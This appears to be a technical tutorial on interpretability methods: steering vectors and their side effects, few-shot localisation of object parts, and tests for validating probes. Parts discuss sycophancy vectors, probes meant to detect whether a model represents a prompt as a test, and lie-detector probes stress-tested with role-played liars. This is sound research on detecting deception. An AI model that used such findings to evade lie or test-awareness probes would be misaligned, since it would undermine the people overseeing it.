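A steering vector may work less well on prompts unlike those used to build it. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour to the prompts, then tested vectors built without those instructions. Across datasets, steering effects with and without the instructions were correlated, at 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but steering was weaker on average with them. Vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings, which is a drawback for steering a model towards something it rarely does.

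A change of task can matter more. Subbiah and colleagues built their vectors from short questions, such as how to improve public speaking, and then used the vectors to steer summaries and emails. Many traits became much weaker, particularly in summaries. Headings and second-person narration transferred badly in both models, while the style of a tweet became stronger. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because the two settings used different judges and scales. Combining vectors was even harder. Going from one trait to four at once weakened the traits and made the text less coherent, whichever way the researchers combined the vectors.

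Transfer can also show whether a model represents two behaviours as one concept. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other kind of sycophancy as on its own. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, but the factual vector changed it by only 19. Examples of one kind could therefore be enough to reduce both in Gemma, but reducing both in Llama would require examples of each.

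### Side effects on other behaviours

A steering vector can change the intended behaviour and many others as well. To measure this, Ong and colleagues steered each behaviour at five strengths and had a language model score every answer on all 67 behaviours, on a scale from 1 to 4. This took about 128,000 answers per model. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and other behaviours showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20–0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors.

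Steering tended to make answers either more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative, or more terse, and this pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. A test of only the intended behaviour could easily miss it.

Side effects also depend on which of two behaviours someone steers. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs like these. The cosine of two steering vectors cannot predict this difference in sign because it is the same in either order. This limits the common shortcut of assuming that a low cosine means little interference. Cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best alternative measure of similarity explained 23%.

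Ong and colleagues instead use a map learned from unsteered text to estimate how the added vector will change activations a few layers later, then apply a probe for each other behaviour at that later layer. The method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease for 68–78% of the side effects it flagged. This is accurate enough to help decide what to test first, but not to replace testing.

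Steering can change behaviours that seem unrelated to its target. Siu and colleagues found that steering to reduce false statements changed how often models agreed with left-leaning opinions, by up to 28% towards the left in one case and 25% towards the right in another. Social behaviours such as sycophancy were the most prone to unintended changes.

Steering is specific to the extent that it changes only what it should. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three parts. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay intact. Control specificity means that closely related behaviour is preserved, and robust specificity means that it is preserved even on unusual or adversarial inputs. They found that vectors meant to reduce needless refusals mostly maintained general and control specificity but made models easier to manipulate with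 adversarial prompts.

For our person, general specificity would mean the steered model still writes clearly and answers as many questions correctly as before. Control specificity would mean it still states well-founded answers confidently. To test robustness, they could repeat the comparison on new topics and with users who demand a definite answer. Ong and colleagues' result for uncertainty suggests also measuring whether the more cautious answers leave out information that the original ones contained.

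## Locating an object part from a network's filters

Locating an object part, such as a sheep's head, relies on labelled positions and the grid of activations that each filter produces. By contrast, a steering vector changes a whole answer, and most probes and CAVs score a whole input.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets via Multi-Shot Learning*, used these grids to locate parts after a person had labelled only 3 to 12 images. One intended use was teaching a robot on the spot where a cup's handle is. Newer networks allow much simpler methods, but this one makes it easy to see how much the labels contribute.

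### Building the graph

The person draws a box around the part in a few images and assigns each box to a template, such as "head from the front" or "head from the side". The method then searches the last nine convolutional layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, for useful patterns. A pattern is one filter paired with a usual place in the image. It can shift from that place within a square of about 75 by 75 pixels.

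The result is an And-Or graph with four layers. An AND node combines all the nodes below it, and an OR node takes the best-scoring one.

| Layer | Type | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part | OR | Takes the best template | A sheep's head |
| Template | AND | Combines all its patterns | A black head seen from the front |
| Pattern | OR | Takes the best unit in its square | A corner of the nose, or the neck beside the head |
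| Unit | – | Gives one filter's activation at one position | – |

The labels determine the top two layers, so the search only has to choose patterns for each template. It tries every filter at every place and gives each candidate a score. With fixed weights left out of the symbols, the score is

score = average over boxed images of (R − M − N − C) + 5 · average over all images of (R − M − D)

- R is the response of the pattern's best unit.
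- M grows with the distance between that unit and the pattern's usual place.
- N measures how badly the unit's position fits those of nearby patterns in the layer above.
- C is the error in the part's centre when the method infers it from this pattern alone.
- D grows with the usual distance between the pattern and the part.

The first average favours patterns that respond at a consistent distance from the boxed part. But in the three-box experiments, each of the three templates had only one box, so this average covered a single image and many accidental patterns would have scored well. The second average covers all the images of the category, most of them unlabelled, and filters out many of these accidental patterns. For example, a filter that responded to a fence post beside one sheep's head will be inactive in most other pictures.

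The search keeps the highest-scoring patterns, about 4,600 per template on average. All patterns share the same fixed weights, because one box provides far too little data to fit a separate weight for each. Zhang and colleagues used the same values for every animal.

A pattern can recur without belonging to the part. By design, the graph includes context such as the neck, which helps locate the head. Grass below a grazing sheep's head could also pass the test, and it would then cause errors on a sheep photographed indoors.

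### Parsing a new image

To find the part in a new image, the method works from the bottom of the graph to the top:

1. It crops the image to the object, resizes it and runs it through the network.
2. For each pattern, it picks the unit with the best balance between a strong response and a small shift. It starts with the highest network layer and uses those positions to constrain the layers below.
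3. For each template, it looks for the centre that best fits all the patterns. Every pattern has a stored offset from the part, so its position implies a centre.
4. It takes the template with the highest total score and returns that template's centre, with a box of the average size drawn for that template.

In step 3, the penalty for each pattern is the squared distance between the centre it implies and the chosen centre, with the distance capped at 37 pixels. Suppose three patterns imply that the head's centre is 100, 104 and 180 pixels from the left. Without a cap, the best centre would be their average, 128. With the cap, a centre at 102 has a penalty of 2² + 2² + 37² = 1,377, and one at 128 has a penalty of 28² + 24² + 37² = 2,729. The method therefore picks 102, and the third pattern has no influence on the position.

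### Results with three and twelve boxes

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on photographs of six kinds of animal from the PASCAL dataset. They mainly compared it with Fast R-CNN, a standard object detector that they trained on the same boxes. They counted a predicted centre as correct if it fell inside the part's true box. A stricter measure required the predicted and true boxes to share at least half of the total area they covered.

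| Part | Boxes | Correct centre, graph | Correct centre, Fast R-CNN | Sufficient overlap, graph | Sufficient overlap, Fast R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3 | 73.0% | 32.7% | 29.2% | 15.5% |
| Head | 12 | 75.1% | 54.5% | 34.6% | 31.3% |
| Torso | 3 | 87.7% | 66.9% | 50.7% | 40.0% |
| Torso | 12 | 88.5% | 78.4% | 59.5% | 52.9% |

The graph's advantage is largest with three boxes and on the easier measure. Its overlap scores are lower because it never learns the size of the part in a given image. A box with the right centre but one and a half times the true width and height has an overlap of 1/2.25, or 0.44, and counts as a miss. With twelve boxes, Fast R-CNN came within about 3 points of the graph's overlap score on heads.

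Nine extra boxes raised the graph's centre accuracy by only 2.1 points for heads and 0.8 for torsos. Zhang and colleagues conclude that three boxes were already enough to identify most of the relevant units, and recommend adding new templates rather than more boxes for existing templates.

### Supervision beyond the boxes

The method used much more information than the three boxes. VGG-16 had learned to classify objects from 1.3 million labelled photographs, and the researchers then tuned it on images of the target animal to distinguish that animal from background. They also cropped every image to the animal's true bounding box, so the method never had to find the sheep before finding its head. They used the unlabelled images to determine which patterns counted as stable. Zhang and colleagues describe no separate set for this purpose, so these images may have overlapped with the test images.

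The comparison with Fast R-CNN is reasonably fair because it had the same cropping and tuning. Tuning alone does not explain the graph's success. On a collection of bird photographs, an earlier method that represents a part by whole filters located heads from three boxes with an average error of 0.233, measured as a share of the bird's diagonal. The same method did worse with a network tuned on birds, at 0.327, while the graph reached 0.112. But someone who has three boxes and an untuned network, with no other pictures of the animal, should not expect these results.

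### Asking about images that the graph explains badly

The person's choice of images and templates is another source of information. In a follow-up, Zhang, Cao and colleagues, in *Mining Object Parts from CNNs via Active Question-Answering*, had a program choose the images, a form of active learning. The program runs the current graph on all the unlabelled images, selects one and shows a person where it has placed the part and which template it has used. There are five possible answers:

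- The position and template are correct.
- The template is correct but the position is wrong.
- Both are wrong.
- The part needs a new template.
- The part is not visible.

After any of the middle three answers, the person draws a box, and the program refines a template or adds a new one.

To choose an image, the program estimates how much a label would improve the graph's fit to the whole collection. Under the simplifications used in the experiments, the estimated gain from labelling image x is proportional to

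gain(x) = (average score of labelled images − score of x) · Σ exp(−4 · d(x, z))

The sum runs over all images z, including x itself, and d is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two images' activations in the top convolutional layer, weighted by reliability. An image therefore ranks high if the graph explains it badly and many other images resemble it, which keeps the program from using questions on unusual poses. Suppose one image scores 6 below average and has five near neighbours at a distance of 0.05. Its gain is about 6 × 5.1 = 31. An image that scores 10 below average but resembles no other has a gain of about 10, so the program asks about the first one.

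On the bird photographs, the original method had an error of 0.108 with 20 boxes on randomly selected images. With questions, the error fell to 0.063 with 10 boxes and 0.043 with 20. In the 2017 experiments, 12 boxes spread evenly over three templates gave an error of 0.076. Other details may have differed between the papers, but this also suggests that a sensible spread of templates reduces error more than extra random boxes do.

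However, the person did more work than the number of boxes suggests. They answered 28 questions to produce the ten boxes and 112 to produce the 20, because many answers only confirmed a correct result or reported that the part was not visible. Confirming a position is still quicker than drawing a box. The savings were largest for small parts. For noses, muzzles and beaks in the PASCAL images, ten boxes and about 24 questions gave an error of 0.164, compared with 0.297 for Fast R-CNN with 30 boxes.

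In 2018, Zhang and colleagues published a method for building an explanatory graph without part labels. A single filter often responds to several parts, so the method splits its responses into separate patterns by checking which patterns occur together, and in what arrangement, across many images. Each node is one pattern, and edges link patterns that respond together and keep a stable relative position. A person then needs labels only to select the nodes that belong to the part they want.

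### Why lobster heads stayed hard

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on 30 kinds of animal from ImageNet, a larger collection. With three boxes, it located the head's centre in 83.2% of images on average, but in only 41.1% for lobsters. Using twelve boxes raised the lobster figure to just 44.7%. With three boxes, the method located lobsters' front legs in 77.7% of images, above the 71.2% average for front legs, so it did not fail on lobsters in general.

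The follow-up shows the same plateau. These are its errors for heads, again as a share of the animal's diagonal:

| Animal | 10 boxes | 20 boxes | 30 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobster | 0.121 | 0.120 | 0.136 |
| Turtle | 0.208 | 0.122 | 0.092 |
| Average of 30 animals | 0.113 | 0.097 | 0.091 |

The error for turtles was initially much larger than for lobsters, but more boxes cut it by more than half. More boxes did not help with lobsters. One explanation is that VGG-16 has no filters that respond reliably to lobster heads, in which case no number of boxes would be enough. A shortage of templates is less likely to be the cause, because the follow-up could add new ones.

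But with ten boxes, the lobster error was close to the average for all animals, so the low centre accuracy may partly reflect small heads, where a small error puts the centre outside the true box. The search may also miss information that the activations contain. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but one could do so by boxing several hundred lobster heads and training a probe on the same activations to recognise the patches that contain a head. If the probe worked on new images, the features would be adequate and the problem would be in the search.

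### Few-shot localization with vision transformers

Today a person would probably start with a self-supervised vision transformer, such as Meta's DINOv2 or DINOv3. These networks divide an image into small square patches and compute a vector of activations for each. They are trained without human labels, yet patches showing the same part of different objects often have similar vectors.

The simplest way to find a part is to label one point on it, take the vector of that point's patch, and find the most similar patch in the new image. *Object-centric Task Representation and Transfer using Diffused Orientation Fields* (2025) uses this method in robotics. A person marks keypoints on one object, and DINOv2 transfers them to a new object the robot encounters, without further training.

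This matching is useful but makes many errors. SPair-71k tests how well a network matches points, such as a left eye or a wheel, between different objects of the same class. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a recall of 58.7% for the network's largest version, 2.6 points above its predecessor. *INSID3* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) reports matching 50.6% of points to within 10% of the object's size, using a version with 304 million parameters.

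They traced some of the errors to position. In DINOv3, a patch on the left of one image tends to resemble patches on the left of another, whatever the two images show. To remove this bias, they ran an image of random noise through the network. Noise has no meaningful content, so regular structure in its activations mostly reflects position. They took the 500 directions that accounted for most of these activations and removed them from every patch vector h:

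h′ = h − BBᵀh

where the columns of B are the 500 directions. This raised accuracy from 50.6% to 52.0% in the large model and from 45.0% to 50.0% in a smaller one.

Cuttano and colleagues outline a whole part in a new image using one labelled image, whose mask marks every pixel of the part. Their method, INSID3, groups the new image's patches into regions with similar activations. It then finds each patch's closest match in the labelled image and keeps the regions with at least one match inside the mask. Among these, it selects the region whose average vector is closest to the average inside the mask. Finally, it adds other regions that are similar to both the mask and the selected region.

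On PASCAL-Part, a test with 56 parts, the selected region alone had a mean overlap of 36.2% with the true part. The last step, adding the other regions, raised this to 50.5%.

*FoRIS* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) improves the results with the same frozen DINOv3 network. Among other changes, it lowers the score of patches that resemble the background regions of the labelled image that are easiest to mistake for the target. The table compares both methods with GF-SAM, an earlier method that combines DINOv2 with a segmentation model trained on masks. PACO-Part is a harder test with 303 parts.

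| Method | PASCAL-Part, 1 mask | PASCAL-Part, 5 masks | PACO-Part, 1 mask | PACO-Part, 5 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GF-SAM | 44.5% | 51.2% | 36.3% | 41.9% |
| Cuttano and colleagues | 50.5% | 57.1% | 38.7% | 46.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | 55.8% | 63.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

These figures are mean overlaps, so they cannot be compared with the 2017 figures, which are shares of correct centres. Supervision is easier to compare. The two newer methods need no labels in pretraining, no tuning on the category and no unlabelled images of it. Cuttano and colleagues chose their three settings once, on a collection of everyday photographs, and used them for every test.

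Both part tests still make the task easier in one way, because *Matcher* (2023), which introduced them, crops every object to its bounding box, as Zhang and colleagues did. A mask also contains more information than a box or a point. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, it labels all 4,096 patches as inside or outside the part, and INSID3 uses the outside ones as negatives. Masks take longer to draw, and Cuttano and colleagues list the lack of support for boxes and points as a limitation.

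The results still depend on the quality of the pretrained features. Cuttano and colleagues ran their method on whole objects with different networks, retuning its settings for each. The mean overlap was 57.6% with DINOv3, 45.1% with DINOv2 and 33.2% with the image generator Stable Diffusion.

### Thin structures and the choice of layer

Current methods also have cases like the lobster heads. Hu and colleagues tested their method on blood vessels in retinal photographs and on roads in aerial images. With one mask, the overlap was 19.7% for vessels and 13.3% for roads. With five masks, it rose to only 21.5% and 13.5%.

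The researchers investigated the low overlap for vessels by trying other layers and resolutions. A vessel covers only a small part of a patch, so the patch's activations mostly represent the background. With one mask, the overlap was 19.7% at the default setting, which was the last of 24 layers at 1,024 pixels. It rose to 41.7% three layers earlier at 2,048 pixels, so the network had represented the vessels much better than the first result suggested. Extra masks also helped more in some of the other layers. At the thirteenth layer and the higher resolution, using five masks instead of one raised the overlap from 31.9% to 42.0%.

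The best of so many combinations will score somewhat lower on new data, and 41.7% is still poor. Even so, the result is a reason to try a few other layers and a finer grid before concluding that the features are the problem when more labels stop helping.

### Telling left from right

A network's features can also confuse parts that come in pairs, such as matching a left eye to a right eye. Wang (2026), in *When Position Favors the Wrong Part*, found that these left-right swaps made up 32.0% of DINOv2's errors on SPair-71k.

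To study them, Wang computed activations for each image and for its mirror image. If F is the vector at a point and F′ is the vector at the same point of the mirrored image, then

O = (F − F′) / 2

is the component that changes sign when the image is mirrored. It can help distinguish left from right, whereas the component that stays the same should do no better than chance on average. Using O to choose between the correct part and its counterpart, DINOv2 was right 70.7% of the time.

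A rule that uses only horizontal position within the object's box was right 70.3% of the time, so Wang separated the cases by which part position favoured. When the correct part was on the same side of the object in both images, DINOv2 was right 86.7% of the time. When its counterpart was on that side instead, for example because the animal faced the other way, accuracy fell to 19.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Position was a confound, but it was hidden in the overall score because it favoured the correct part about three times as often as the wrong one.

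MARCO, a model adapted for matching points, did much better in the difficult cases, at 86.2%. Much of the improvement came from a trained component that turns the grid of activations into a finer one. In a separate comparison with the rest of the model unchanged, this component raised accuracy in these cases from 34.1% to 88.8%, even when Wang averaged its output back to the original grid size. The original grid therefore already contained the information needed to tell left from right, but comparing individual patch vectors did not recover it.

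Someone who wants to locate a left eye should therefore test the method on animals facing each way and report the results for each direction separately. They should also check the final positions, because a method that is better at telling two known points apart may not be better at locating them. When Wang used O to guide the search in another matching model, this corrected 330 errors but introduced 315 new ones.

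## Judging the result against controls, other methods and a plain prompt

A hidden bias like the one behind the left-right swaps can make any of these methods look better than it is. Four tests help expose such problems. Refitting the probe on random labels takes minutes, so it comes first. Collecting labels from a second source takes longer, and intervening on the model takes longer still. The last test compares the method with simpler ways to state the concept, including a plain prompt.

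### Random labels

A probe can score well because the network represents the concept, or because the probe is flexible enough to learn almost any labelling. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to distinguish the two. Its probes used the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, each word in the vocabulary was given a fixed random tag, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags only by memorising the tag of each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

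| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real tags. But the large network also memorised random tags almost perfectly, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer to choose. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer scored 0.6 points lower on the real tags than one on the first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

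Words recur in a text, but our person's 20 answers don't. A random label on one answer carries no information about another, so accuracy on held-out answers should average about 50%. The person needs to know how far it can stray from 50% by luck:

1. Cross-validate the probe on the real labels. Suppose it gets 15 of the 20 answers right when each is held out.
2. Shuffle the labels among the answers and repeat the whole procedure 199 times. If the real run kept the best of five layers, every shuffled run must do so too.
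3. Count the shuffled runs that got at least 15 right. If nine did, the chance of such a score without any real signal is about (9 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 5%.

If 60 of the shuffled runs reach 15, the probe has failed. The medical probes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* passed, with an average AUROC of 0.775 on real labels and 0.488 on shuffled ones.

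Shuffling the labels can't reveal a confound such as length, because it breaks the labels' link to length as well as their link to overconfidence. A probe that detects length will therefore beat the shuffled runs. Fixed random labels, as in the original control task, are a better test. If the answers cover five topics, the person can give each topic a random label, fit the probe on some answers and test it on others about the same topics. A high score means the probe can recognise topics, so its score on the real labels could also come from topics if some have more overconfident answers than others.

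A model may represent a concept even when a probe for it has low selectivity. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), probes on two Pythia models read random word labels more accurately than two properties of sentence structure at every stage of training. Word identity is very easy to read from the residual stream, whereas the structural properties depend on the rest of the sentence. Selectivity for both properties still rose during training, which suggests that the models were learning something about them.

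A difference of means needs a different kind of random label. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, reanalysed directions meant to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test. An earlier study had built them from 204 matched pairs, with activations aᵢ and bᵢ. Noël flipped the sign of each pair at random:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1

Each random direction is an average of the same differences, but has no consistent meaning. Across four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt formats, the random directions reached 70–116% of the published scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, and the random directions averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other.

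Chance scores were this high partly because the score was the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, in either direction. The prompts were also very easy to separate, because the "test" prompts were multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.993 on them. Almost any direction that picks up format will separate such prompts to some degree. Noël concludes that these scores are poor evidence that the models have the concept, not that the models lack it.

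### Labels from another source

The easiest new source to add is a new wording of the contrast. Noël also wrapped identical task texts in six instructions that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, and built a direction from each of the 36 pairings. Directions from the same wording but different texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while those from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37. Among the Qwen2.5 models, whether larger models scored higher or lower depended on the wording. Someone who builds pairs this way will gain more from writing several wordings than from adding texts to one of them.

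A stricter test uses examples that other people collected for other reasons. Three studies from 2026 show how much performance can fall.

**Language proficiency.** Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tested whether models represent how well a learner writes. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, graded on the European CEFR scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. They fitted five kinds of linear and nonlinear probe to every fifth layer of seven embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search and comparison. Their baseline was a classifier trained on essay length, average sentence length and average word length. The scores below are quadratic weighted kappas, which measure agreement with the human grades and penalise large errors more than small ones. A score of 1 is perfect agreement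 and 0 is chance.

| Method | Held-out essays from the same collections | Essays from a collection left out of fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Three measures of length | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The baseline fell too, so part of the loss may reflect differences between the collections, such as how they assigned grades. But the probes' lead over the baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so they lost most of what the activations had added. A probe that recognises the collection can guess the grade fairly well without judging the writing, because in the Italian collection 804 of 806 essays had a grade of B1 or lower, while in one of the English collections only one essay of 488 was below B1.

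The medical truth study separated the possible causes by changing one thing at a time. The researchers paired each of 500 exam questions from the MedQA collection with a correct and a wrong answer. A language model then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, a clinical note and casual speech. The researchers trained the main probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions, in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For the specialty test, they fitted separate probes on seven specialties and tested them on eight others.

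| What changed | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Exam collection, to MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Exam collection, to MedMCQA | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA the probes' AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.60, barely better than guessing. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA items to look like MedQA left it at 0.56, so question format was not the reason. The researchers suspect the cause is how the exam's wrong answers are written, but they reached this explanation only by elimination. The drop for style is less certain than it looks, because the researchers used each style's test questions to pick the best layer for that style. Other ways of choosing the layer gave drops of 0.08 to 0.16.

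Some of the loss was easy to repair by fitting on a mixture of the four styles, which raised the AUROC on the three non-textbook styles by 0.061 on average and lowered it on textbook prose by at most 0.03. For one model, the best threshold on the probe's 0-to-1 scale ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style, so a probe that still ranks answers well on a new source may need a new threshold.

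**Lies under role-play.** In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers, using 15 characters with about 100 questions each. They then tested eight published probes, plus a chat-adapted version of one of them.

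In the first condition, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character. In the second, the true and the false answer both followed the character's prompt. Three further tests each set the truth against one confound:

- *Likelihood:* earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more likely than the true one.
- *Belief:* the system prompt gives a character a false private belief, such as 7 × 6 = 13.
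- *Compliance:* the false answer obeys a formatting rule and the true answer breaks it.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A score near 0 means that the probe ranks false answers above true ones.

| Examples used to fit the probe | Own prompt | Same prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
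| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
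| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most published probes scored well in the first condition, but several scored far lower in the second. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Nearly all the probes failed the compliance test, which suggests that they partly detect whether an answer follows instructions. The one exception had ranked answers the wrong way round in the first condition, so its success on that test means little.

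The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression trained on simple facts about cities, translations and chemical symbols. Its advantage comes mainly from extra examples in which the system prompt demands wrong answers, so the true answer goes against the prompt and is also less likely. This is the same remedy as crossing overconfidence with length. The probe's perfect scores on the confound tests are unsurprising, because the researchers designed its training examples to remove those confounds. Its score of 0.98 with a shared prompt is stronger evidence, because the training examples contained no characters like the ones in that test. Other confounds probably remain, since in Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confound tests but scored 0.17 with a shared prompt.

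The verdict also depends on the intended concept. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a plain assistant. Someone testing whether a character is sincere would want a flat-earther's claims to score as honest, so they would need different labels for the same answers.

The person could label another 20 answers from different users and about different topics. The detector fails this test if it works on fresh answers from the original transcripts but does no better on the new ones than a prediction based on answer length. If the labels cover several sources, the person can instead leave out one source at a time and test the detector on it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this with types of social situation.

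### Intervening along the direction

Even a probe that works on new sources may read a concept that the model doesn't use, so the next test is an intervention.

The simplest intervention is to add a multiple of the direction, as in steering, and compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same length. The TCAV significance test makes a similar comparison for very small movements. Our person's direction would fail this test if it changed stated confidence no more than random vectors do. It would also fail if subtracting it made correct and incorrect answers equally hesitant, which would suggest that it represents confidence in general.

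Deleting the direction is a common alternative. With w scaled to length 1, it replaces h with

h′ = h − (h · w)w

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting a concept usually leaves the information in place. Task accuracy after the deletion therefore doesn't establish whether the model needed the concept, though researchers often assume it does.

Jiang explains this with a network that stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y). If a probe reads the first copy, deleting the probe's direction gives (0, y). That probe stops working, but a new one can read the second copy. If later layers use the first copy, the model fails even though h still contains y. If they use the second, the model's output doesn't change even though it depends on y.

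Both outcomes occurred in small networks trained on artificial tasks. In a task that required tracking how deeply brackets were nested, deleting the probe's direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by almost a third, yet a refitted probe still read the depth perfectly. In a task that required detecting whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, a refitted probe scored 0.988, compared with 0.987 before the deletion.

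A better test repeats the deletion, fitting a new probe each time, until no linear probe beats chance. It then compares the damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy this way, while random deletions reduced it by less than 3%. On the bit-string task, one model lost only 0.02% after a single deletion but almost everything after repeated deletions. Jiang's evidence comes from models with at most 410 million parameters, and the method misses information that only a non-linear probe can read. It also needs enough labels to tell when a probe has fallen to chance, and 20 are too few. Our person should add the direction rather than use deletion.

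Two details affect which direction and layer to use. Fitting a probe on standardised activations and then converting its weights back to the original scale inflates the weights on activations that barely vary, so the resulting direction may carry no more of the network's variation than a random one. The plain difference of means avoids this. In all the pretrained models Jiang tested, the probe was most accurate several layers after the layer where deletion did the most damage, which fits Bajwa and Poesio's finding about steering.

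An unsuccessful intervention matters more for a steering vector than for a detector, because a detector can work well with a feature that has no effect on later layers. Even a successful steering vector needs checks for side effects.

### Simpler ways to state the concept

A probe that passes the other tests may still be unnecessary if a classifier that uses only the text, or prompting a model directly for the concept, works as well.

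The medical study tested such a prompt by asking the model whether an answer was medically correct and measuring the probability it gave to "Yes", which requires no labels. The probe's average AUROC was 0.05 and 0.04 higher than the prompt's in the two smaller models, but the methods were within 0.01 of each other in the two larger ones. In those larger models, the prompt's performance also dropped less when the writing style changed. It therefore makes sense to try this question before fitting an accuracy probe. The probe's remaining advantage is that it takes little compute to run, as in Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini.

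### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to include it. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, 10 and 20 in Gemma-2-2B and 20 and 31 in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from machine-written descriptions of SAE features.

Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives by including the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. The negatives were the Gemma model's own answers. For detection, the researchers used about 72 new examples per concept, some of which contained a related word in a different sense.

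For steering, each method answered ten instructions per concept at 14 strengths. Five instructions served to choose the strength and five to test it. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score 0. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method beat the SAE feature, with ties counting as half a win. All figures are averages over the four settings, except those for full fine-tuning, which cover only the smaller model and 20 concepts.

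| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 | Win rate against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| Fine-tuning of activations (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| Fine-tuning of small added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| Vector trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
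| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE feature, chosen with the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Main direction in paired differences (LAT) | 0.712 | 0.127 | 45.8% |
| Main direction in the positives (PCA) | 0.652 | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 | 34.3% |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – | – |
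| Input times gradient | 0.246 | – | – |

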